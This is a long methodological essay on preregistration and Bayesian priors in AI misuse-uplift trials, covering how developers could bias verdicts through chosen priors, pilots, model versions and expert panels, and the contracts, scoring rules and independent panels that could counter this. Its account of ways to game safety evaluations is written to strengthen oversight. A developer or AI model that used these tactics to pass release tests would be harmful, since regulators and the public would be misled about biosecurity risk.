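Preregistering a prior shows that the developer chose it before seeing the data, but not that the developer believes it. Spiess (2017), in *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, makes this point about estimators, the formulas that turn data into an estimate. An investigator who commits to an estimator in advance can still choose one that favours the answer she wants.

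The same is true of priors, because whoever chooses the prior also chooses how it biases the estimate. If AI access really doubled success, repeated trials the size of Hong and colleagues' would typically give an estimate of only about 1.17 under the sceptical prior, even if that prior had been registered a year earlier.

Spiess's solution is to take the choice of bias away from the investigator. Suppose she wants her estimate τ̂ to be close to some target t, whatever the true effect τ is. If she may use only unbiased estimators, her average squared miss splits into two parts:

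$$E(\hat\tau - t)^2 = E(\hat\tau - \tau)^2 + E(\tau - t)^2$$

She can't affect the second term, so she does best by minimizing the first. That means estimating the truth as precisely as she can, which is now in both her interest and the public's.

The analyst can still use her expertise to improve precision, for instance by adjusting for participants' earlier laboratory experience. Spiess shows that this adds no bias if the adjustment for each participant uses only other participants' outcomes. She could even divide the data among colleagues, let each search for a good adjustment in one part, and apply that adjustment to another part.

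A developer should therefore not supply the prior that biases the estimate, even if it files that prior in advance. The regulator can forbid any bias or fix its strength and direction. As Spiess acknowledges, an honest investigator who could choose the bias might produce a more accurate estimate overall than either rule allows, and this matters most in small studies.

The result also doesn't hold for every decision rule. A developer usually wants its estimate below a threshold rather than close to a target, and then imprecision can help. Suppose the true risk ratio were 3 and the AI model passed whenever the estimate fell below 2. The model would pass about 27% of the time in a trial as imprecise as Hong and colleagues', but only about 2.5% of the time in one ten times larger. Bates and colleagues likewise observe that a company bluffing with a placebo would prefer small, cheap trials. The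 rule must therefore account for the estimate's uncertainty as well as its value.

### Letting the developer's knowledge in

Excluding the developer's beliefs from the analysis entirely would waste information. The developer has tested earlier versions, knows what data went into training, and has seen how often the model makes mistakes in a laboratory procedure. A rule that ignores this knowledge can delay a harmless product or require a larger study than necessary.

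Bates and colleagues offer a way to use this knowledge without trusting it. Before the study, the developer chooses from a menu of contracts, each of which caps the developer's later profit at the study's cost multiplied by an evidence score called an e-value. An e-value is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis, here that the model is dangerous, is true. The developer of a dangerous model therefore earns back no more than the study's cost on average, whichever contract it picks.

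Suppose a success rate of 20% or more is unacceptable, and the developer believes the true rate is 5%. It can bet on that belief using a score that compares how well the two rates predict each participant's result. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each success multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If 38 of 40 participants fail, the final score is about 43, so a $1 million study allows a profit of up to $43 million. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.

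The developer could bet on a whole prior instead of a single rate by averaging the scores for different rates. This would not let it pass without data, as the sceptical prior could, because the score stays at 1 until data arrive. Betting against its real beliefs would only lower its own expected reward. Stopping early does not weaken the test either, because each new participant is at best a fair bet for a developer with a dangerous model. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that the agent adapts as they run.

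No AI regulator is likely to cap profits participant by participant. But Bates and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, a company that maximises average profit would choose an all-or-nothing contract, which amounts to an ordinary test with an error rate of c/R. A developer that is confident its model is safe can express that confidence by paying for more participants, because it has a good chance of passing the larger trial.

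A more direct approach is to ask for the prior and penalise bad forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a penalty or reward that makes an honest probability the best one to report. The Brier score, published in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the developer must state the probability that a large independent study will find at least a doubling, and it privately believes 25%. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. If it reports 4% instead, the expected penalty rises by 0.0441 points to 0.25 × 0.96² + 0.75 × 0.04², or 0.2316.

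At $1 million a point, that comes to about $44,000, which is trivial if a report below 5% allows a release worth $1 billion. To make honesty more profitable, the regulator would have to charge about $23 billion a point, and even an honest developer would then expect to lose more than $4 billion. A separate fine can therefore get a developer to report its prior honestly only when the report has little influence on the release. Kasy and Spiess avoid this problem by using the decision itself as the reward. Their condition for truthful reporting is mathematically the same as the definition of a proper scoring rule, with the chance of approval in place of money.

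Scoring also requires an outcome the developer can't influence. If the developer runs the later study itself, it can forecast low uplift and then make the forecast come true through weak elicitation.

These models identify rules that a self-interested developer could not exploit if it behaved as assumed. They don't estimate how often or how much real analysts distort their results. People also don't always respond to incentives as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a leading scoring rule and found that people reported their beliefs less truthfully when given information about the incentives.

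## Does preregistration restrain analysts?

In Kasy and Spiess's model, a filed plan works because the decision-maker applies the registered test and assumes the worst about any missing result, but real readers and journals often do neither. Evidence on how registration works in practice comes from comparisons of registered and unregistered studies in medicine, psychology and economics. Registration was not randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, so the differences may have other causes.

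### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, came into use around 2000. Researchers registered all 25 later trials before publishing the results, but did not do so for the earlier ones.

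Registration could have caused the drop by preventing researchers from switching outcomes. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

However, all the trials in this sample published after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a few possibilities. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Industry gave money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to exclude, because approvals of heart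 drugs had been falling since about 1998.

Another weakness is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, even if it had already begun. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, two of them as early as 1991. Those researchers could not have used the registry to specify their outcomes in advance, although they may have done so in unpublished protocols.

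### When journals decide before the results

A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but in only 44% of the registered reports.

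This gap is too large to dismiss, but preregistration explains at most part of it. A registered report also removes the journal's preference for positive results, and with it much of the author's reason to look for them. Researchers also choose whether to use the format, and may do so when they doubt the hypothesis, for instance when repeating someone else's experiment. The heart trials largely avoid that problem because everyone had to register after 2000, but comparing trials from before and after can't separate the effect of registration from other changes over time.

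### Registration without a plan

Researchers who register a study on the American Economic Association's registry must supply only basic details, and about half attach no analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this variation in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* to separate the effect of registering a study from the effect of having an analysis plan. They gathered 15,992 test results from 314 randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, and 44 of those had a full analysis plan.

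The main method was a caliper test, which compares the number of results just above and just below the threshold for significance. Without selective reporting, the two counts should be similar. A surplus just above the threshold suggests that researchers, journals or both have favoured significant results. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced this surplus, but it was smaller in trials with a full plan, at least around the usual 5% threshold. Among preregistered trials, those that discussed statistical power or sample size also showed less sign of selective reporting.

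Part of the reason may be the loose definition of preregistration. A trial counted as preregistered if its researchers registered it before the listed end date, and only 29 of the 314 had been registered before they started. The association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials that met even this loose definition. Randomised trials in economics also already show little selective reporting, so registration has little to improve.

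Researchers who write full plans may already be more careful than those who don't. Preregistration was much more common in the top journals and less common among researchers who worked alone. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association between plans and cleaner results might not hold if plans became compulsory, because people who do the minimum would then write them too. They also cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in medical journals' results near the cut-offs after registration became a requirement, and this is some evidence against reading too much into the heart trials.

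Brodeur and colleagues also filed a plan for their own study, after collecting the test results but before recording which trials had plans. They still call their work exploratory because they can't prove that they filed the plan before running any analysis.

### Departures that nobody reports

Even a detailed plan does little to restrain researchers if they can ignore it unnoticed. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol or, if none was public, its registry entry. The team counted any disclosed change of outcome as correct reporting, because researchers often have good reasons to make one.

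By that standard, 58 of the 67 papers still needed correcting. Thirteen omitted at least one planned primary outcome. Together, the papers added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. They did better on primary outcomes, reporting 76% of the planned ones correctly, so many of the discrepancies involved secondary outcomes that may not have changed a paper's conclusion.

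Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 papers. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. All five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that the letters cited. Registration allowed anyone willing to spend several hours on each trial to find the discrepancies, but the journals had not used it to prevent them.

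These results fit earlier work. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 similar studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies also looked at the direction of the changes and found that they favoured significant results in half the trials. Outside medicine, Brodeur and colleagues describe Franco and colleagues' study of survey experiments whose full questionnaires were on record. About 40% of the papers left out an experimental condition, and about 70% left out an outcome.

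### Sponsors, and findings of no effect

These comparisons mostly involve academics who want publishable results. A developer that tests its own AI model is more like a drug company. To isolate the sponsor's influence, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial.

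Unpublished trials seem to account for most of the difference, and Oostrom concludes that preregistration may help. HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* reports that the sponsorship effect has declined since 2005, when registration began to be required, but as with the heart trials, other things also changed over that period. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examines trials of drugs awaiting approval. Among trials the sponsors had not preregistered, the number of results jumped at the 5% significance threshold, which suggests that financial pressure can affect what companies report.

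All this research is about excess positive findings. In a misuse study, a null result is usually the suspicious one, so a fall in positive results from 57% to 8% would not be reassuring and could even be what the developer wanted.

Preregistration should still work in misuse studies, because an analyst who fixes the outcome in advance can't later choose one to make an effect appear or disappear. If developers were selecting outcomes to hide uplift, registration should lead them to report uplift more often. No evidence here tests that prediction, and there are too few uplift studies to run a caliper test. A sample-size calculation also matters even more in a plan for a misuse study than in one for an economics trial, because it shows how informative a null result would be.

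### Does a Bayesian need to register?

A common objection is that Bayesians have no use for preregistration. Bayes' rule doesn't include the date of the analyst's plan, so two analysts with the same prior, likelihood and data must reach the same posterior, even if only one of them preregistered.

That is correct for someone who analyses all her data for her own use, but readers of a published paper can't tell from it whether the prior came first. Suppose an analyst sees the Hong trial's result and then counts the trial twice by writing a prior with the same centre and spread, a risk ratio of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.651 on the log scale. The probability that AI access at least doubles success falls from 7.7% with a flat prior to 2.2%, so the AI model now passes the 5% cut-off used earlier. The prior would look harmless to a reader because its 95% range is broad, from 0.22 to 2.83.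 A time stamp from before the trial would rule out this double counting.

A complete registry entry also tells readers how many outcomes the analyst measured, which they need for Giordano's correction for selective reporting.

The Bayesian can answer that readers should replace the analyst's prior with their own. If the data are public, this is a good answer, and it makes the date of the analyst's prior much less important. But it doesn't reveal an outcome that the analyst measured and left out. Developers may also have to keep some data secret for security reasons, and a safety framework that ties release to a probability has to specify whose prior it uses. In those cases, the developer's prior affects the decision, and readers need to know when it was written.

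### What a Bayesian misuse study should fix in advance

The Hong trial is a useful precedent for registering outcomes and tests, but not for registering a prior, because Hong and colleagues added their Bayesian model after seeing the results. A developer planning a Bayesian study would have to specify at least eight things in advance: the outcome, the likelihood, the prior, the effect threshold, the probability cut-off, the alternative priors to report, the stopping rule, and the AI model's version and elicitation.

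A preregistered plan should specify the prior numerically. In the earlier calculation, the width of a prior centred on no uplift could decide the verdict, so an analyst who registers only "a weakly informative prior centred on no effect" can still choose the verdict later by setting the width. The plan should also give the source of the numbers so that readers can check whether the evidence supports them.

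The alternative priors and the stopping rule need the same precision, since a developer could otherwise choose them to suit the result.

Here is what a short entry might look like. The study and its numbers are invented.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Completion of all three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Assessors do not know who had the AI model. Dropouts count as failures. |
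| Likelihood | The log of the observed risk ratio follows a bell curve, with a standard error calculated from the counts. No pooling across tasks. |
| Prior | Normal for the log risk ratio, with mean 0.405 and standard deviation 0.7. This gives a median ratio of 1.5 and a 95% range from 0.38 to 5.9. Source: forecasts from six outside virologists, attached with the method for combining them. |
| Effect threshold | A risk ratio of 2. |
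| Probability cut-off | Release without extra safeguards only if the probability of a ratio of 2 or more is below 5%. |
| Alternative priors | Flat; mean 0 with standard deviation 0.35; mean 0.81 with standard deviation 0.5. Report the verdict under each. |
| Stopping rule | 200 people per group and a single analysis after the last session. |
| AI model and elicitation | One saved version, with its file fingerprint. Safety filters off. Twelve hours of training for each participant in the AI group. No change of model during the trial. |
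| Earlier tests | A list of every uplift test on this model or its earlier versions, including pilots, with results. |

Readers can check an entry like this before anyone takes part. The prior gives a 34% probability of at least a doubling, so the developer can't pass without data. If 10% of the control group succeeds, the rule would clear a harmless AI model about 75% of the time and one that doubles success about 6% of the time. The developer should calculate and register those rates too, because they show whether the trial can give a useful answer.

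### What a developer can do before it registers

The table includes the last row because a developer can test its AI model privately before registering a trial. It could run a small pilot on five tasks, then register a full trial of the task with the least uplift. If the pilot results differed only by chance, this choice wouldn't help the developer, because the full trial would use new participants. But if the AI model triples success on one task and makes no difference on another, the pilot helps the developer find the harmless one. The developer could then run and report the registered trial honestly and still give a misleading picture of the AI model.

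Researchers need pilot studies to find out whether a task is feasible and how many participants to recruit, so banning them would be a mistake. Requiring developers to disclose their pilots is more practical, though outsiders would have trouble telling whether any were missing.

A developer could also run a trial in secret and register it afterwards as if it had not yet been run, or run several and register only the one that gave a favorable result. Repeated trials would be expensive in the laboratory but cheaper with computer-based tasks.

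A developer can also influence the estimate by choosing which version of the model to test. Developers save many intermediate versions while they train a model, then add safeguards to the final one. A trial of an early version, or of one that refuses most biology questions, may show little uplift even if the released model could provide more once someone gets around its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model on general benchmarks to get a better score. A developer that wanted a low risk estimate could likewise test several variants and report the result for the weakest, though McCaslin and colleagues give no example of this in an uplift study.

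### Registration proposals for AI

The proposals from 2025 and 2026 address some of these gaps. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should name the exact version they tested, say which safeguards were active and describe any attempts to get around them. For full marks on elicitation, they must also give details such as the limits on computing time. This makes it harder for a developer to hide that it tested a weak version or put little effort into the test, but it can supply all of this information after seeing the results.

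A separate STREAM criterion requires developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer could meet the literal wording by stating that it had not. STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, and its main criteria cover automated benchmarks rather than uplift trials.

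The standard's invented sample text shows how lenient a registered threshold can be. In the example, a developer tells the UK and US government institutes before testing that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that novices' success rate rises by at least 30 percentage points. If the control group succeeded 6.6% of the time, as the Hong control group did, the rate would have to rise more than fivefold to meet that condition.

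*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about how researchers handle a plan. It calls for registration in advance, a public protocol with its version history, and an explanation of each departure as it happens. It also asks researchers who have to change a measure during the study to report both the original and the revised analysis. If Hong and colleagues had followed that rule, readers would know how many people in each group met the original standard for virus production.

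At the guidelines' third level of transparency, an independent party confirms that the registration is complete and came before data collection. That would make it harder to register a finished trial as new. The registration guideline calls for a statistical analysis plan but doesn't mention priors, and the guidelines on statistical evidence and sample size concern p-values and significance levels. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

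Public registration can conflict with security, since someone might misuse a detailed protocol for a weapons-related task. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want national AI safety institutes, such as those in the US and UK, to run a confidential registry. Developers would file their plans there, independent experts would review the methods before data collection, and approved auditors could inspect the plans later. The review makes this closer to a registered report than to an ordinary registry entry. Someone outside the company could object to an easy threshold or a task that almost nobody can finish while they could still be changed.

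With a confidential registry, outsiders could not check reports for departures from their plans the way Goldacre and colleagues did. Their experience with the medical journals suggests that the institute would have to routinely compare each report with its plan and publish what it found. It could also publish the number of registered trials without revealing their methods, so that outsiders would know if some results never appeared.

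Under any of these proposals, a developer could still register a prior that favors the result it wants, because registration fixes when the prior is chosen but doesn't ensure that it is reasonable. An expert reviewing the plan could object to the prior, but would need some basis for proposing a different one.

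## Priors set by outside experts

A forecast from people outside the company could supply that basis. The Hong trial allows a direct test, because outside forecasters predicted its main outcome before they could know the result.

### How the forecasts for the Hong trial turned out

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each estimated what share of novices would complete all three core tasks if they had AI, and what share would if they did not. Active Site approached the researchers in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over, so its preregistered plan did not include the forecasts. The table gives median forecasts.

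| Source of the prediction | Success without AI | Success with AI | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial team's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Chance is very unlikely to explain the error in the forecast for the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27%, a group of 77 people would have four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. The forecast for the control group was much less clearly wrong, since with a true rate of 12%, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

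Superforecasters came closest on the success rates and virologists did worst. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, although the same ordering appeared in more than 75% of their resamples of the data. But a prior for uplift depends on the ratio between the two rates, and on that measure the virologists did best. They expected novices to do fairly well with or without AI, and their ratio of 1.3 almost matches the 1.32 from the later Bayesian analysis by Hong and colleagues. (A ratio of two medians need not match any individual's forecast, so this may be partly luck.)

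Whoever picks the panel can therefore still influence the verdict. With the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier, a prior centred on the superforecasters' ratio leaves a 19% probability that AI access at least doubles success, while one centred on the virologists' ratio leaves 6.5%, close to the 5% cut-off. A developer could ask only virologists and defend this by saying they know the subject best.

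Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. That is close to the control group's actual rate, so the panel had moved from a prior that would hold back almost any AI model to one that would favour the developer.

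The forecasters also agreed much more closely than the evidence justifies. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, even before allowing for newer models. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the result and one another's forecasts brought the panel's estimates closer together. An analyst who set a prior's width from the spread of those estimates would therefore make it far too narrow.

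The forecasts were still useful. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers calls preregistered predictions "a very useful reference point" and says the surprising result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Without a record of what people expected, anyone could have claimed afterwards that the result was obvious.

### Errors in the other direction

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of interventions on average, although the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A panel that gave extra weight to its most confident members would probably do worse.

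This optimism helps the sponsor of a drug trial but works against the developer in a misuse study, so the developer could reasonably ask the panel to lower its estimate. Someone would then have to decide by how much, and it isn't clear that a correction based on social science applies to novices in a laboratory.

It would also be the wrong correction for some forecasts about AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI models would reach various capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this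 only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Outside experts expected AI to take much longer than it did to pass a written test about laboratory work, and then overestimated how much it would help novices do the work. Developers didn't cause either mistake, but a prior based on the first forecast would have been much too reassuring.

The two surveys' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had met that condition by the time of the Hong survey, yet the median forecast there for a similar event was again 0.3%. The panels and exact questions differed, so this does not prove that the forecasts are inconsistent. Experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the Hong panel's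 answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%. Decision-makers need to know about this disagreement, which the median does not show.

### Turning opinions into a prior

Structured elicitation is a way to get a probability distribution from experts instead of one best guess. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a well-known protocol for this.

A facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence and some practice in judging probabilities. Each expert then privately states a plausible range for the unknown quantity, along with a median and two quartiles that divide the range into four parts the expert considers equally likely. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows the results to the group. The experts discuss their differences, then try to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them.

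Suppose an expert gives a median risk ratio of 1.5, with quartiles at 1.1 and 2.1. A normal prior on the log scale that fits those answers has a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the analyst doesn't have to invent that number.

Combining several experts' priors is harder. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) describes a cancer trial for which nine clinicians completed a questionnaire about a new radiotherapy schedule. Each divided 100% probability among ranges of possible improvement in two-year disease-free survival. Two of the distributions did not overlap at all, and some clinicians were much more confident than others.

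The simplest solution is arithmetic pooling, which averages the percentages for each range. This gave a median improvement of 11 percentage points and an 8% probability that the new schedule was worse. Logarithmic pooling uses the geometric mean instead, so a range is ruled out if even one expert gives it zero probability. Two of the clinicians had no overlap in the ranges they considered possible, so logarithmic pooling would have ruled out every range. Spiegelhalter and colleagues strongly prefer arithmetic pooling.

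The pooling method could also decide the outcome of a misuse study. Suppose one member of a two-person panel holds the sceptical prior from the earlier calculations and the other holds the forecast-based prior. After the Hong result, arithmetic pooling gives a 7.9% probability of at least a doubling, so the AI model fails, while logarithmic pooling gives just under 5%, so it passes. A panel therefore has to commit to a pooling method before anyone sees the data.

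Experts can also be wrong even when their opinions are elicited better. Spiegelhalter and colleagues discuss a trial of neutron therapy, for which ten clinicians and physicists gave their opinions before seeing any results. Their average opinion slightly favoured neutrons, equivalent to a hazard ratio of 1.18 (values above 1 favour neutrons). Earlier randomised trials, which used different doses, had given an estimate of 0.57. The new trial's interim estimate was 0.66, much closer to the earlier trials' estimate than to the experts'.

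Where earlier trials exist, they therefore seem a better starting point than opinion. But Spiegelhalter and colleagues advise against using their results unaltered, because conditions differ between trials. They suggest shrinking the earlier effect, widening the prior distribution, or both. For AI misuse, widening is easier to justify than shrinking, since a newer model might well help novices more than the models in the Hong trial did.

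### A standard set of priors

Another approach is to use several priors instead of looking for a single correct one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend a "community of priors" that covers the views of reasonable people. It includes a neutral prior that adds as little information as possible to the data, a sceptical one, and an enthusiastic one centred on the effect that the trial's designers hoped to find. In a misuse study, the effect is harm, so the enthusiastic prior becomes a pessimistic one.

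Their rule is to choose the prior that the result has to overcome. The analyst should check whether a trial that seems to show an effect would convince a sceptic, or whether one that seems to show little or no effect would convince an enthusiast otherwise. A developer that reports little uplift would therefore have to convince someone who expected a large one.

A formula sets the priors' widths. The sceptic's prior gives a 5% probability that the effect exceeds the one the trial was planned to detect, and the enthusiast's gives a 5% probability that there is no benefit. The Hong team planned for a ratio of 2.15, so both priors have a standard deviation of 0.465 on the log scale. After the trial, the probability of at least a doubling is 2.1% with the sceptic's prior, 7.7% with the neutral prior and 24% with the pessimist's. The AI model would fail, but it would pass if a trial ten times larger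 had the same success rates, because the pessimist's probability would then fall below 0.1%.

A developer can bend a formula less easily than an opinion, but it can still influence the planned effect that goes into the formula. If it said that its trial was designed to detect a ratio of 1.3, even the "pessimistic" prior would put less than a 1% probability on a doubling before anyone took part. Outsiders would have to set the planned effect as well, perhaps at the effect threshold.

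*Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of Bayesian statistics in health technology assessment, supports using standard priors of this kind. It notes that subjective priors "tend to show predictable biasses" and that ready-made ones can help identify a reasonable range of opinion. It also says analysts should state the evidence behind any prior they expect others to take seriously.

### Assuming the worst

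Experts may be able to defend one statement about a risk but not a whole distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference, which engineers developed for safety-critical software, takes the least favourable result across all of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates this method to robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how much conclusions change with their inputs.

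Suppose that a success rate of 20% or more is unacceptable, and that an outside panel will say only that it is 50% confident the rate is 5% or lower. Twenty novices then try the task with the AI model and all fail. The worst prior puts half the probability at exactly 5%, because that is the safe value that fits the failures least well. It puts the other half at exactly 20%, the unacceptable value that fits them best. The posterior probability of an unacceptable rate is then:

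$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80^{20}}{0.5 \times 0.80^{20} + 0.5 \times 0.95^{20}} \approx 3.1\%$$

Every prior that agrees with the panel's statement gives this figure or a lower one, so the model passes a 5% cut-off whatever else the panel believes.

A worst-case prior can prevent a model from ever passing. If the panel says only that it is 50% confident the rate is below 20%, the worst prior puts half the probability just below 20% and half at 20%. No realistic amount of data can separate the two, so the probability of an unacceptable rate stays near 50%. In the first example, a single success would also keep the model from passing, because the worst prior would move the safe half to a rate of zero, which one success rules out.

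The remedy is to ask the panel to specify slightly more of its prior. If the panel is 50% confident that the rate is between 1% and 5%, a study in which two of 50 people succeed gives at most a 1.4% probability of an unacceptable rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian analysis as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The method is therefore stricter when the experts can justify less of the prior. That seems reasonable for dangerous products, though it will delay some harmless ones.

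The panel's confidence still strongly affects the result. If the panel were 90% confident instead of 50% that the rate is 5% or lower, five failed attempts in a row would be enough to pass. A developer that chose the panel could look for experts willing to say 90%.

Publishing one worst-case prior for everybody to use would also be a mistake. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, shows that the worst prior depends on the question. A prior that is worst for the probability of exceeding a threshold may not be worst for the average failure rate, and using it for the wrong question makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies.

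### Who chooses and pays the expert

All these methods assume that the experts say what they believe. An expert who hopes the developer will hire her again has a reason to give an estimate that suits the developer instead. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to submit a yearly audit, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that an audit often cost less than proper measurements would have, and that many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit.

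The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected half of the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the real cost of the work.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
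- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

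Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed, so the experiment doesn't show that random assignment or central payment would be enough without the repeat readings. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The comparison between emissions audits and priors is weakest on repeat checks, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but nobody can measure the correct prior. A dishonest auditor misreports the instrument's reading, whereas an expert may sincerely hold an opinion that suits the developer. Assigning experts at random would help, because the developer could no longer search for one whose honest view suits it. Repeat checks would work better for the uplift study itself, since an independent team could rerun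 part of the trial.

### Who could set the prior in 2026

Government AI security institutes, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and auditors working under state laws in Illinois and California could in principle set priors, but it is unclear whether any of them has that task. The power to test models or audit a company's safety procedures does not necessarily include setting priors, so a developer that cites one of these bodies as a check on its prior should be able to show that the body's mandate covers this.

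A security institute has the advantage that developers don't pay its staff, although it may depend on them for access to their models. An embedded evaluator would know more about the model, including results from earlier versions. But if the developer can choose and dismiss the evaluator, the arrangement has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system. The same is true of an auditor the developer hires, even when a law requires the audit. An auditor might also check only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework's prior was reasonable.

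The METR post proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year, with institutes in charge or AI companies contributing to a common fund. This could reduce the dependence on individual developers. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, but the post's author expects later trials to be quicker to set up and says adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place.

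A common fund alone would not make the trials independent. The Frontier Model Forum already pools industry money, and it had a seat on the board that authorised publication of the Hong trial. In Gujarat, the plants also lost the power to choose their auditors. To do the same for uplift studies, an institute could draw the experts at random from a public list, pay them a fixed fee from the fund, and file their prior before the trial begins.

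Short release schedules are another reason to keep a panel ready. The METR post notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and that four new frontier models appeared during the Hong trial. A panel that first met when a developer was ready to launch would be under pressure to agree quickly.

Regular trials would also let the institute score the experts on their earlier forecasts, using scoring rules like those discussed above. Parry and colleagues have already done this on a small scale, ranking their respondents on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. One trial is too little evidence for excluding virologists from a panel, but after several the institute could choose experts by their forecasting records rather than their job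 titles.

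## What drug regulators demand of a sponsor's prior

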